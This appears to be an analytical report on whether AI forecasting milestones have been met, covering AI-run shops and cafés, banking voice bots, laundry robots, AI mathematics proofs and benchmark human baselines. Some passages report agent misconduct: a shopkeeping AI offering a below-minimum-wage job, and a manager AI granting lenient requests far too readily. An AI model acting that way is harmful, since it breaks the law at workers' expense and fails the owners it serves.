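Anthropic also added a second AI as a manager to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, the shopkeeping AI tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. People still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and settled the AI's trickier disputes with customers.

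Models do much better in Andon Labs' simulation of this business. According to IntuitionLabs, the leading models made thousands of dollars on average, compared with $844 for the human baseline. In the real shop, however, Anthropic's employees enjoyed talking the model into losing money.

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a real storefront. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and an instruction to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). The shop, Andon Market, sells books, games, prints and candles. Luna ordered too many candles early on, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*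 reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

The founders were right. By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

An AI-run café in Stockholm has done no better. Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), citing an Associated Press story, reports that the café took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 in roughly its first month. Mona got the electricity connected and obtained a permit for outdoor seating, but it also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that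 Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, until they told it that the eggs would probably explode.

Andon Labs thinks the repeated orders happened because earlier ones had dropped out of the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in.

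The losses don't show that AI is worse than people at running a shop, because many new shops lose money in their first months and nobody gave a human manager the same budget and location. Luna also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's strongest model at the time. Luna's individual mistakes are better evidence. It wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it, and took no serious action against a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts until Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

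These experiments, though, mostly test a different job from the one in the 2031 forecast. Luna and Mona are managers who do the ordering, pricing and hiring, while people do most of what O*NET lists for a salesperson. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants who greet customers and restock the shelves, and Fortune (2026) reports that the AI hires people for physical tasks it can't do. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that the job felt close to managing the shop alone, with the AI keeping a checklist.

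Luna does take part in sales. SFGate's reporter wanted a can of Olipop, a soda, but the clerk was not allowed to ring it up. The reporter had to order it from Luna by telephone, and Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. The sale eventually went through, but the clerk the shop was paying to be there would have been faster. An AI that adds to the wage bill in this way can't do the job "more cheaply", as the survey requires.

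### Phone banking and laundry

The same survey had two narrower items that resemble parts of shop work, each with a standard to meet. One was to provide phone banking "as well as human operators can, without annoying customers more than humans", including one-off jobs such as ordering a replacement card. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2024. A scorer could test it by randomly assigning callers to a person or a machine, then comparing how many problems each solved and how annoyed the callers were.

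Companies have run something close to that test, but without random assignment. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising and managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank apologized and reversed the cuts. The Swedish payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that its text chatbot did the work of 700 agents with equal customer satisfaction. A year later its chief executive said that cutting costs had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people again.

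Both cases involve older models than those available now, and one bank's botched rollout can't show what a leading lab could build in a year. AI can probably handle routine banking calls about as well as an operator, so the milestone may well be feasible in the survey's sense. The question remains open because of the clause about annoyance: some callers are annoyed simply to be talking to a machine, and the item makes no exception for them.

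The other item was laundry folding, where respondents expected AI to match the median shop employee by about 2022. That year Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues, in *SpeedFolding*, described a two-armed robot that could fold a crumpled garment in just under two minutes on average, with a 93% success rate. It was much faster than earlier robots, which managed three to six garments an hour, but a shop employee can fold a T-shirt in a few seconds.

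Robots have since become more reliable and better at handling unfamiliar clothes. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that its robot had folded laundry for over two hours without interruption in a home that was new to it. Weave Robotics, which began selling a folding robot for homes in early 2026, said the robot takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold a load, with remote staff helping when it gets stuck. That is useful to someone who hates folding, but much slower than folding in a shop.

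So the laundry milestone was probably still unmet in early 2026, about four years after its 50% date. The survey didn't measure how fast the median employee folds shirts. A scorer could do so in an afternoon with a stopwatch, but no such test exists for "retail salesperson".

### Why job numbers don't settle it

The United States had 3,998,100 retail salespersons in 2025, on a median wage of $17.03 an hour, and official projections show "little or no change" in their number by 2035. That projection and the forecast for 2031 could both come true, because the forecast is about feasibility. Shops might keep employing people at $17 an hour because switching to a new machine is more trouble, even if the machine is slightly cheaper to run.

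Jobs can also disappear without any machine doing them better. When someone buys shoes online, nobody greets them, brings out another size or bags the box. Customers do some of that work themselves, warehouses handle some, and the rest doesn't happen. An older forecast on the *Retail Sales Worker* page of the jobs site CareerFitter was that online shopping would reduce demand for sales staff, although physical shops might compete by offering better service.

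Call centers, where AI could more easily take over the whole conversation, show how confusing the numbers can be. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, found employment 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. Yet the Philippine industry association says that its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*

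Both can be true, since the Philippine figure includes other kinds of outsourced office work and some companies may have moved calls from expensive countries to cheaper ones. A fall of 5.3% is also small enough that better websites or a weak economy could account for much of it. Neither number measures whether AI or a person gives callers better help.

### If you ignore the advantages of being human, what is left of selling?

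The survey's instruction to ignore the advantages of simply being human makes little difference for a truck driver, but it may exclude much of a salesperson's job, since people often buy things partly because they like or trust the seller.

In an experiment from before the chatbot boom, Luo, Tong and colleagues (*Machines vs. Humans*, 2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from either a voice bot or a person. The bot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones when it didn't disclose that it was a bot. Purchases fell by almost 80% when it disclosed this at the start of the call.

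A scorer who follows the survey's instruction would probably ignore that fall, since the bot was just as competent either way, and conclude that it had matched the skilled workers. But a shop owner could not ignore the fall. The calls were highly structured and covered a single product, so the result may not carry over to someone choosing a sofa. Still, it shows that following the instruction can turn a clear failure into a success.

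The most sensible reading excludes the customer's preference for a human as such and counts everything the human does. A good salesperson notices that a jacket pulls at the shoulders, or that a customer is embarrassed about the price. A machine could in principle do these things too, so they are part of the job. On this reading, the job still includes plenty of selling, and AI has not reached the milestone, mainly because no robot yet does the physical half of the work in an ordinary shop.

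Andon Market raises the opposite problem, since some of its visitors presumably come because an AI runs it, and the survey has no instruction to ignore the advantages of being a machine. This advantage has hardly mattered so far. When IEEE Spectrum spoke to the clerk an hour into a shift, two customers had come in, and both had taken free pins and stickers and left without buying anything.

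## Which milestones resolved most cleanly, and what do they share?

Some of the clearest outcomes in the surveys, and some of the least accurate forecasts, are in mathematics. In 2016, the combined forecast gave AI even odds of matching the best Putnam entrants in about 34 years, and of "routinely and autonomously" proving theorems fit for top journals in about 43. Grace and colleagues report that researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 22 years and to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27. These forecasts correspond to dates from 2045 to about 2060.

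AI had solved a full set of Putnam problems by the end of 2025, and in November 2026 a mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the Millennium problems. Hardly anyone disputes that the answers are correct, but people disagree about how much of the work AI did by itself, and some of the forecasts set a condition on that.

### Olympiad and Putnam

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high-school students, is a good example of how to grade an AI, though the 2016 survey had no item about the Olympiad. Contestants get six new problems over two days and can earn up to seven points on each. Google DeepMind ran a version of its Gemini Deep Think model on the problems within the contestants' time limit. The Olympiad's own coordinators marked the model's proofs by the rules they use for students and gave them 35 out of 42 points,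 the minimum for a gold medal.

OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model. Three former Olympiad medalists graded the proofs and had to agree on every mark. OpenAI had chosen these graders itself, which made the result more open to objection than Google's. But it published the proofs, so any mathematician could mark them again.

Both models won gold but were not the best entrants, because they failed the sixth problem, which some students solved. The public also had no access to a model as good. When the research project MathArena tested the models then on sale, the best scored about 13 points, too few for a bronze medal. Forecasters who predict that AI will win gold therefore have to specify whether an unreleased model counts. It does under the 2016 survey's definition of "feasible", which covers what a leading lab could build.

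The Putnam is a harder exam for undergraduates, with 12 problems worth 10 points each. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human had scored 90. Those problems had been public for almost a year. The startup Axiom then ran its system on the December 2025 exam, when the problems were new. It solved eight of the 12 within the exam time and the other four over the following days.

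The survey item requires AI to do "as well as the best human entrants" and has no time limit. A scorer who insists on exam conditions could object to Axiom's extra days, but that objection would soon lapse, since a lab with a year to work on it could surely have sped the system up. The milestone was met about 24 years before its 50% date.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Putnam graders know the answers in advance, but a new proof of an open problem needs experts to read it, which can take months and end in doubt. In February 2026 OpenAI tried First Proof, a set of research problems whose authors had found solutions but not published them. OpenAI said afterward, based on experts' feedback, that at least five of its attempts had "a high chance of being correct", which is hard to score as a success or a failure.

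Most of the recent results avoid this problem by using Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes out every step of a proof as code, and a small program checks that each step follows from the ones before. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, supplies the standard definitions and theorems.

OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture shows how fast a milestone can resolve. The mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991 that waves focus very intensely only for brief periods, so the focusing at a typical moment is much milder than at the worst one. People had proved this in two dimensions by 2019. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension on October 18, 2026, using a newly constructed differential equation, and that the company had a Lean version the next day. OpenAI published both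 later that month. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to turn around, which people had proved only up to three dimensions.

The same announcement included a proof of the existence of Yang–Mills theory, another Millennium problem. Unlike the other result, this proof had no Lean version for a computer to check, so physicists were still reviewing it when OpenAI announced it.

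The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). There was no paper, because written versions ran to over 250,000 pages.

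One day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers had made four checks:

- Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in number theory had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
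- Several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted the four questions behind these checks eight days before the announcement, as Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

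### Why was there so little argument?

The Riemann hypothesis differs from translation and retail mainly in that its wording was settled before anyone solved it. Nobody could later make the problem easier or claim they had always meant something harder. The release also had a public date, and people with no stake in Anthropic could run the checks on their own computers.

A fixed standard also makes it clear when a milestone hasn't been met. In August 2026 some people thought that Claude had already proved the hypothesis. Howlett explained in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that it hadn't, though it had made significant progress on a related problem. Three months later the answer was yes, with no need to change the question.

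Mathematical claims can still be wrong in ways a proof checker won't catch. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Live in the Future, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that the model had found solutions already in the literature, and called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". The proofs may well have been correct, but it takes someone who knows the literature to find out that they weren't new.

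Another weak point is whether the code matches the claim. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof, certified in Lean, that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up" to infinite speeds. According to Torres, a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem in Lean is still proved, but readers can't use the code to confirm the written argument. Alpöge's proof avoided this problem because it had no written argument to compare with the code.

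Mathematicians can be certain of this proof, but they can't yet follow it. Alpöge posted a short note about his ideas, but an expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have made sense of an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement. The 2023 item required only a solution, so a scorer doesn't need to wait until people understand the new proof. A forecaster who also wanted that should have included it in the item.

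The forecaster's choice of judge also matters. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium problems. Its rules require publication and then at least two years for mathematicians to accept the result. A milestone worded as "Clay awards the prize for the Riemann hypothesis" would therefore still be open, although the hypothesis has been proved.

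The forecasts for these milestones were still poor. A week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Metaculus forecasters expected a proof around 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He adds that some of them probably hadn't updated their forecasts for a while. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent among those asked for a probability gave the Putnam milestone a 5% chance of being met within ten years. It was met months before the ten years were up, so that forecast has a Brier score of $(1-0.05)^2\approx 0.90$, close to the worst possible score of 1.

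### How much did people contribute?

Some milestones require AI to work "autonomously" or "without more input from humans". A scorer can't judge that from a correct proof, only from a record of how the work was done. The table shows what is known about the main results.

| Result | Who or what checked it | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, July 2025 | Contest coordinators (Google), former medalists (OpenAI) | The problems |
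| Unit distance conjecture, May 2026 | Outside mathematicians | The problem, and a companion paper afterward |
| Ten OpenAI results, August 2026 | Lean | Choice of problems, and manuscripts written with the model |
| Local smoothing, October 2026 | Lean | The conjecture and earlier partial results, and help with interpretation afterward |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Lean, and volunteers who ran the checks | Months of guidance from an expert |

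The unit distance conjecture, another of Erdős's, is about how many pairs of points in a set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says a general-purpose model disproved it during a test on a collection of Erdős problems, and calls this the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem. Bloom, who had exposed the false claim seven months earlier, signed the companion paper.

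In August, OpenAI explicitly divided the work between the model and people. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model generated the mathematical arguments, while people helped to prepare the manuscripts and the Lean versions and took responsibility for their correctness. For the local smoothing result, OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organize groups to understand it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "raw research data". Writing up and explaining a proof is real work, but it comes after the discovery, so most people would still call the discovery autonomous.

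The Riemann proof is different. In the statement Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says that he thought of combining two quite different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and that he guided Claude to the right setting for them. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude suggested one of the choices that amazed him, the length of a long chain of constructions at the center of the proof.

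Marcus (2026), a critic of claims about AI, objects in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* to people saying that AI alone solved the problem. He argues that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work for months, and that current AI could not have done it without him. The first point agrees with Alpöge's own account, and Quanta Magazine also describes this result, unlike other recent ones, as having needed its human guide. The second is harder to establish, because a successful collaboration shows what the pair could do together, and nobody has reported giving the same model the problem and the same computing time but no human guide. That experiment will also get harder to run as the proof enters the training data of new models.

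If the 2023 milestone means that AI produces the solution by itself, the Riemann hypothesis doesn't clearly meet it. The Navier–Stokes result might, but there is a dispute about it too. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged OpenAI took on the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge had been using on a related one. OpenAI denies this. Local smoothing is a better candidate. It isn't a Millennium problem, but it had been open for 35 years, and the milestone lists the Millennium problems only as an example of long-standing problems.

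Besides autonomy, the 2016 item on theorems requires that AI prove publishable theorems "routinely" and that its work include "generating the theorems to prove". The best evidence is the 372 results on open problems that OpenAI published on October 6, 2026. The company says a single AI agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

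That sounds autonomous, though a prompt can contain a useful hint. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, and that the most striking result, the weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure.

Whether AI does this "routinely" depends on what a scorer counts. When OpenAI released its ten results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many problems the model had failed to solve. For the October release, OpenAI did report a total of about 4,000 open problems attempted, so the model produced a result on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI describes 63% of those results as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems attempted. A 6% success rate isn't routine, but the release also contained some 230 solved problems, at a cost that Leech and colleagues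 very roughly put at $100 to $1,000 each. The number of results seems the better measure, because no human mathematician solves 6% of the major open problems they look at, and only successes reach journals.

Not all of these proofs will turn out to be correct. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level.

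The clause about "generating the theorems" has the least evidence, because people had posed the problems in all these cases. Mathematicians value good questions highly, and a system that answers other people's questions has shown only part of what the item requires. Leech and colleagues count special cases among the results. A model that proves only a special case has in a sense chosen its own theorem, but this is a weak form of generating one.

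The choice between these readings makes a large difference to the score. The median respondent gave the item a 5% chance of being feasible by mid-2026. The October release came a few months after that date, but within the year that the survey's definition gives a lab to build the system. The forecast adds about 0.90 to the Brier total if a scorer accepts the release as meeting the item, but 0.0025 if the scorer requires AI that thinks up its own theorems.

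### Good enough for the charts

"Publishable" is a prediction about what journal editors would accept, so it is less like a proof than like three other items in the 2016 survey: a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40", a novel or short story "good enough" for the *New York Times* bestseller list, and poker played "well enough to win the World Series of Poker". Each describes a level of skill by naming a public event that is easy to observe but depends on much more than skill.

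AI-made songs have reached several charts. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk", by an AI act called Breaking Rust, topped *Billboard*'s chart of country song downloads. Few people still buy downloads, so a song could lead that chart with about 3,000 sales. That month, a song by the AI singer Xania Monet also entered a *Billboard* chart of radio play on adult R&B stations. Telisha Jones, a poet, writes Monet's lyrics and makes the music with an AI tool, whereas the survey item requires a system that composes the song and produces the finished recording.

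Neither chart is the Top 40, which usually means the upper part of the *Billboard* Hot 100 but can also mean a pop radio chart. A chart can also exclude an AI song that is good enough to reach it. In January 2026 a song by an AI act called Jacub was the most popular in Sweden on Spotify, but the industry body that runs the national chart left it out because it was mostly AI-generated.

A mediocre song may also chart because listeners are curious about a machine or because a label spends heavily on promotion. A blind listening test would be closer to what "good enough" seems to mean. In a 2025 survey of 9,000 people for the streaming service Deezer, 97% could not correctly sort three tracks into AI-made and human-made. That suggests AI can make music that passes for professional work, but most professional songs never come near the Top 40. The item's combined 50% date is late 2027. A judge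 who requires a song to have reached the Top 40 may well reach a different verdict from one who requires only that it be good enough to.

For books, even the event is hard to observe, because an author who used AI for a whole novel has good reasons to keep quiet about it. Such a book could already be on the list without anyone knowing. The newspaper also bases its rankings on sales reports from a selection of shops, rather than just on copies sold, and flags titles that seem to have benefited from bulk orders. The item also allows a short story, but short stories are hardly ever sold as books of their own.

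Poker shows most clearly why checking whether an AI has actually done something can be the wrong test. The World Series of Poker is open only to people, so an AI can't win it however well it plays. Even if the organizers let one in, luck would decide most of the result. The main event draws around 10,000 players. An AI ten times as likely to win as the average entrant would have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, and would need to enter for almost 700 years to have even odds of winning once.

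Researchers can measure skill at poker much faster by having a program play many hands. The usual reason for counting this item as met is a 2019 match in which the program Pluribus played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals. After its developers used a statistical method to remove much of the luck, Pluribus had won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. If Pluribus were no better than its opponents, a result that good would come up about 3% of the time. The match is decent evidence that Pluribus was better than those players at that form of the game, and much stronger evidence than a tournament win would have been.

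## Why does beating the human score on a benchmark not settle the question?

The match between Pluribus and the poker professionals compared the program with particular players at one form of poker. A benchmark with a human score likewise compares a program with particular people on particular tasks, but headlines tend to shorten the result to "AI beats humans". That can mislead if the people tested are not the group specified in a milestone, or if the test leaves out much of that group's work.

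### Which humans?

A "human" score may come from a novice, a typical adult, an expert or the best person in the world. The same person will also do better with an afternoon than with ten minutes, better with a search engine, and probably better when paid for right answers than for a flat fee.

GPQA is a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. On its Diamond subset, the developers recorded an average of about 81% for experts in each question's field and 22% for capable people from other fields who could search the web. But they had picked the Diamond questions partly because the experts got them right and the others got them wrong, which raises the experts' average and lowers the others'. OpenAI later recruited its own experts, who averaged about 70%. A model that scored 75% was therefore below the developers' experts but above OpenAI's. The best models have since passed both groups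 of experts, with scores of 85% to 88% according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026).

Published reports often give too little detail for a reader to work out what a human score means. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmarks that test AI on images and text together. Only 49 have a human baseline. Of those 49, one states a time limit and one gives the screen resolution, which matters if the task is to find a small detail in a picture.

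Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. According to Romero and colleagues' summary, many samples are small or made up of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models often answer different sets of questions, and reports leave out the margin of error.

When a human score is reported without a margin of error, readers can't tell how much it depends on who happened to take the test. Suppose that individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and that five people take the test. The 95% confidence interval for the human average then extends almost 19 points either way, so a model that beats the five people's average by ten points may be no better than people like them. With a hundred people, the interval shrinks to about three points either way. A larger sample doesn't fix the comparison,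 however, if everyone tested is a graduate student and the claim is about typical adults, or if the people answered an easier sample of the questions than the model did.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, and much of it would suit other subjects. Under the standard, evaluators should describe the people who took the test and how they were recruited, give their scores, explain how their test differed from the AI's, and say how they were encouraged to do their best. Evaluators with no human baseline should say why and offer some other comparison. Because the standard covers only reporting, it can help readers discount a result based on five graduate students, but it can't improve the sample.

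### Comparing AI with everybody

Two proposals from 2026 would replace these ad hoc groups with a common reference population.

The Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. People and AI systems would get the same tasks, instructions and tools. Evaluators would then report the percentage of the sample that the AI outperforms on each of ten abilities, such as memory, attention and social cognition.

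This gives "human level" a clear meaning, but a system that beats the median on all ten abilities would do something that well below half of people can do. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would manage it. Because they are related, the real share is larger.

Romero and colleagues want a scale based on the whole world's population. If a proportion $p$ of all people could answer a question correctly, its difficulty level is

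$$L=-\log_B(p)$$

If the base $B$ is 10, a question that one in ten people can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. An AI's level then shows how rare its ability is among people, whichever benchmark the questions came from.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimate the human baseline from existing results, including international school tests. They describe a test's participants to a language model and ask it to estimate how everyone else would have done, so the baseline is partly an AI's estimate. When they checked the method by predicting a full group's results from a subgroup's, the best versions had low errors. But there are no worldwide results to check the larger extrapolation against.

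Neither proposal would help much with scoring the 2016 milestones. Hardly any adults can translate between Czech and Arabic or read a chest X-ray, so beating the median adult at either task provides almost no evidence. Scoring a milestone about the median clothing store employee requires measuring how well clothing store employees perform.

### Transcription: how the human score moved

In October 2016, a few months after the survey closed, Microsoft announced that its software transcribed telephone conversations as accurately as professionals do. The usual measure is the word error rate. If a transcript has $S$ wrong words, $D$ missing words and $I$ extra words, and the speakers said $N$ words, then

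$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) used two sets of American phone calls: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which people chat with friends and family. Microsoft had the recordings transcribed by the commercial service it already used, where one person typed a transcript and another listened again and corrected it.

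IBM soon measured human performance again, for *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). It hired three transcribers, had a fourth check their work, and used the best result as the human score.

| Transcriber | Errors on Switchboard | Errors on CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's professionals, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
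| IBM's best professional, 2017 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM measured a human error rate 40% lower than Microsoft's on the same CallHome recordings. IBM's system would have beaten Microsoft's professionals there, but it made 50% more errors than IBM's own transcriber. Both human figures are legitimate. Microsoft's describes a routine commercial job, and IBM's describes careful work by the best of three people. Agency translators differ in a similar way from translators who have plenty of time and an editor. In August 2017 Microsoft reduced its system's error rate on Switchboard to 5.1%, level with IBM's human figure.

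The task in the survey was to transcribe speakers with varied accents in a noisy place as well as a typical human can. Telephone calls between Americans test little of that. Saon and colleagues also pointed out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appear in the training data, so the systems could have adapted to their voices.

Accents remained a weakness of speech recognition systems for years. *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from five large companies on interviews with Americans. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

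The evidence on noisy speech now favors AI. Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech Recognition in Adverse Conditions by Humans and Machines*, played sentences to British listeners with either artificial noise or pub noise in the background. The large version of OpenAI's Whisper did better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise. That exception makes the milestone harder to score, because pub noise is closer to the survey's "noisy environment" than artificial noise is. Graham and Roll (2024) found that Whisper was less accurate with non-native accents than with native ones, but people also struggle with unfamiliar accents, and the milestone depends on how the two compare.

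Labs have released better speech models since then, so the milestone is very probably feasible by now. The scorers had less evidence in 2023, when one of them tried Whisper on a single noisy recording. A direct test would still need typical listeners and a current model to transcribe the same accented speech in the same noisy room.

### A test made of real tasks

Most benchmarks consist of exam questions or puzzles, which few people are paid to answer. OpenAI designed GDPval to be closer to paid work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy. Experts in each field wrote the tasks, which take a professional seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a price quote for a customer from a spreadsheet and international standards.

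One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes a benchmark in which a professional and an AI each do the same task. Other experts then spend about an hour per task comparing the two results without knowing which is which. When the benchmark came out in 2025, the professionals won narrowly. The AI systems lost mostly because they formatted their work badly or missed an instruction, and less often because they got facts wrong.

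By February 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60% of its comparisons and tied another 14%, as reported by Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* The usual headline figure adds these together to get 74%. This isn't a score out of 100 in which full marks would mean matching a human. If the AI and the professional were equally good, and a share $t$ of comparisons were ties, each would win half of the rest, and the AI's figure would be

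$$\frac{1-t}{2}+t=\frac{1+t}{2}$$

With 14% ties, that is 57%. So GPT-5.2 Pro was well past parity, and it won more than twice as often as it lost.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that GDPval failed as an early warning of automation, because models had matched experts on it while the economic effects of AI were still "muted". The muted effects are weak evidence by themselves, because companies can take years to adopt something that works, and the benchmark was only a few months old.

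The content of the tasks is a better reason for caution. Brand and Burnham explain that each GDPval task provides all the relevant information or expects the AI to find it on the web. The AI gets one prompt and delivers one result. It doesn't have to ask the client what they meant, search through a folder of half-finished files or remember that the company changed its policy last month. About 5% of the tasks ask for work written as if on a date that has now passed, such as an analysis of the energy market in early 2025, which is easier to write in hindsight.

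Brand and Burnham still expect AIs with higher scores to be more useful. They think an AI with a near-perfect score would change office jobs roughly as coding agents have changed programming, where people now spend less time producing work and more time assigning and checking it.

APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, includes some of the mess of real work that other benchmarks leave out. Its tasks in banking, consulting and law come with folders full of irrelevant documents. The top score was 30% in February 2026, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reported 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September. The rise probably reflects very fast progress, but Mercor had also moved to a new version of the test, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

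### Work that somebody has to accept

The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do, such as animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. The projects took the freelancers an average of 29 hours and cost an average of $600. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

The best AI agent managed this on 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark came out in late 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Some of the gain came from a better setup. The newer models could work for up to 24 hours, while earlier models were at first limited to one. The newer models also had over 30 professional programs, and a second AI reviewed each draft as a demanding client would.

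Humans would also score below 100% on this scale, because a second freelancer would not always match the first, but 15.8% is surely far below the human score. Around the end of April 2026, an AI could beat experts at most GDPval tasks and still fail nearly all of these projects, which need 3D models, video and music as well as text.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge. The AI judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human judges had scored it at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI still has trouble operating 3D software.

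In October 2026, Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work, giving six models 11 tasks that included designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that each model got about as much background as a new employee would, its own Google account, and one attempt with no human help. Staff graded the results against the standards they use for one another's work.

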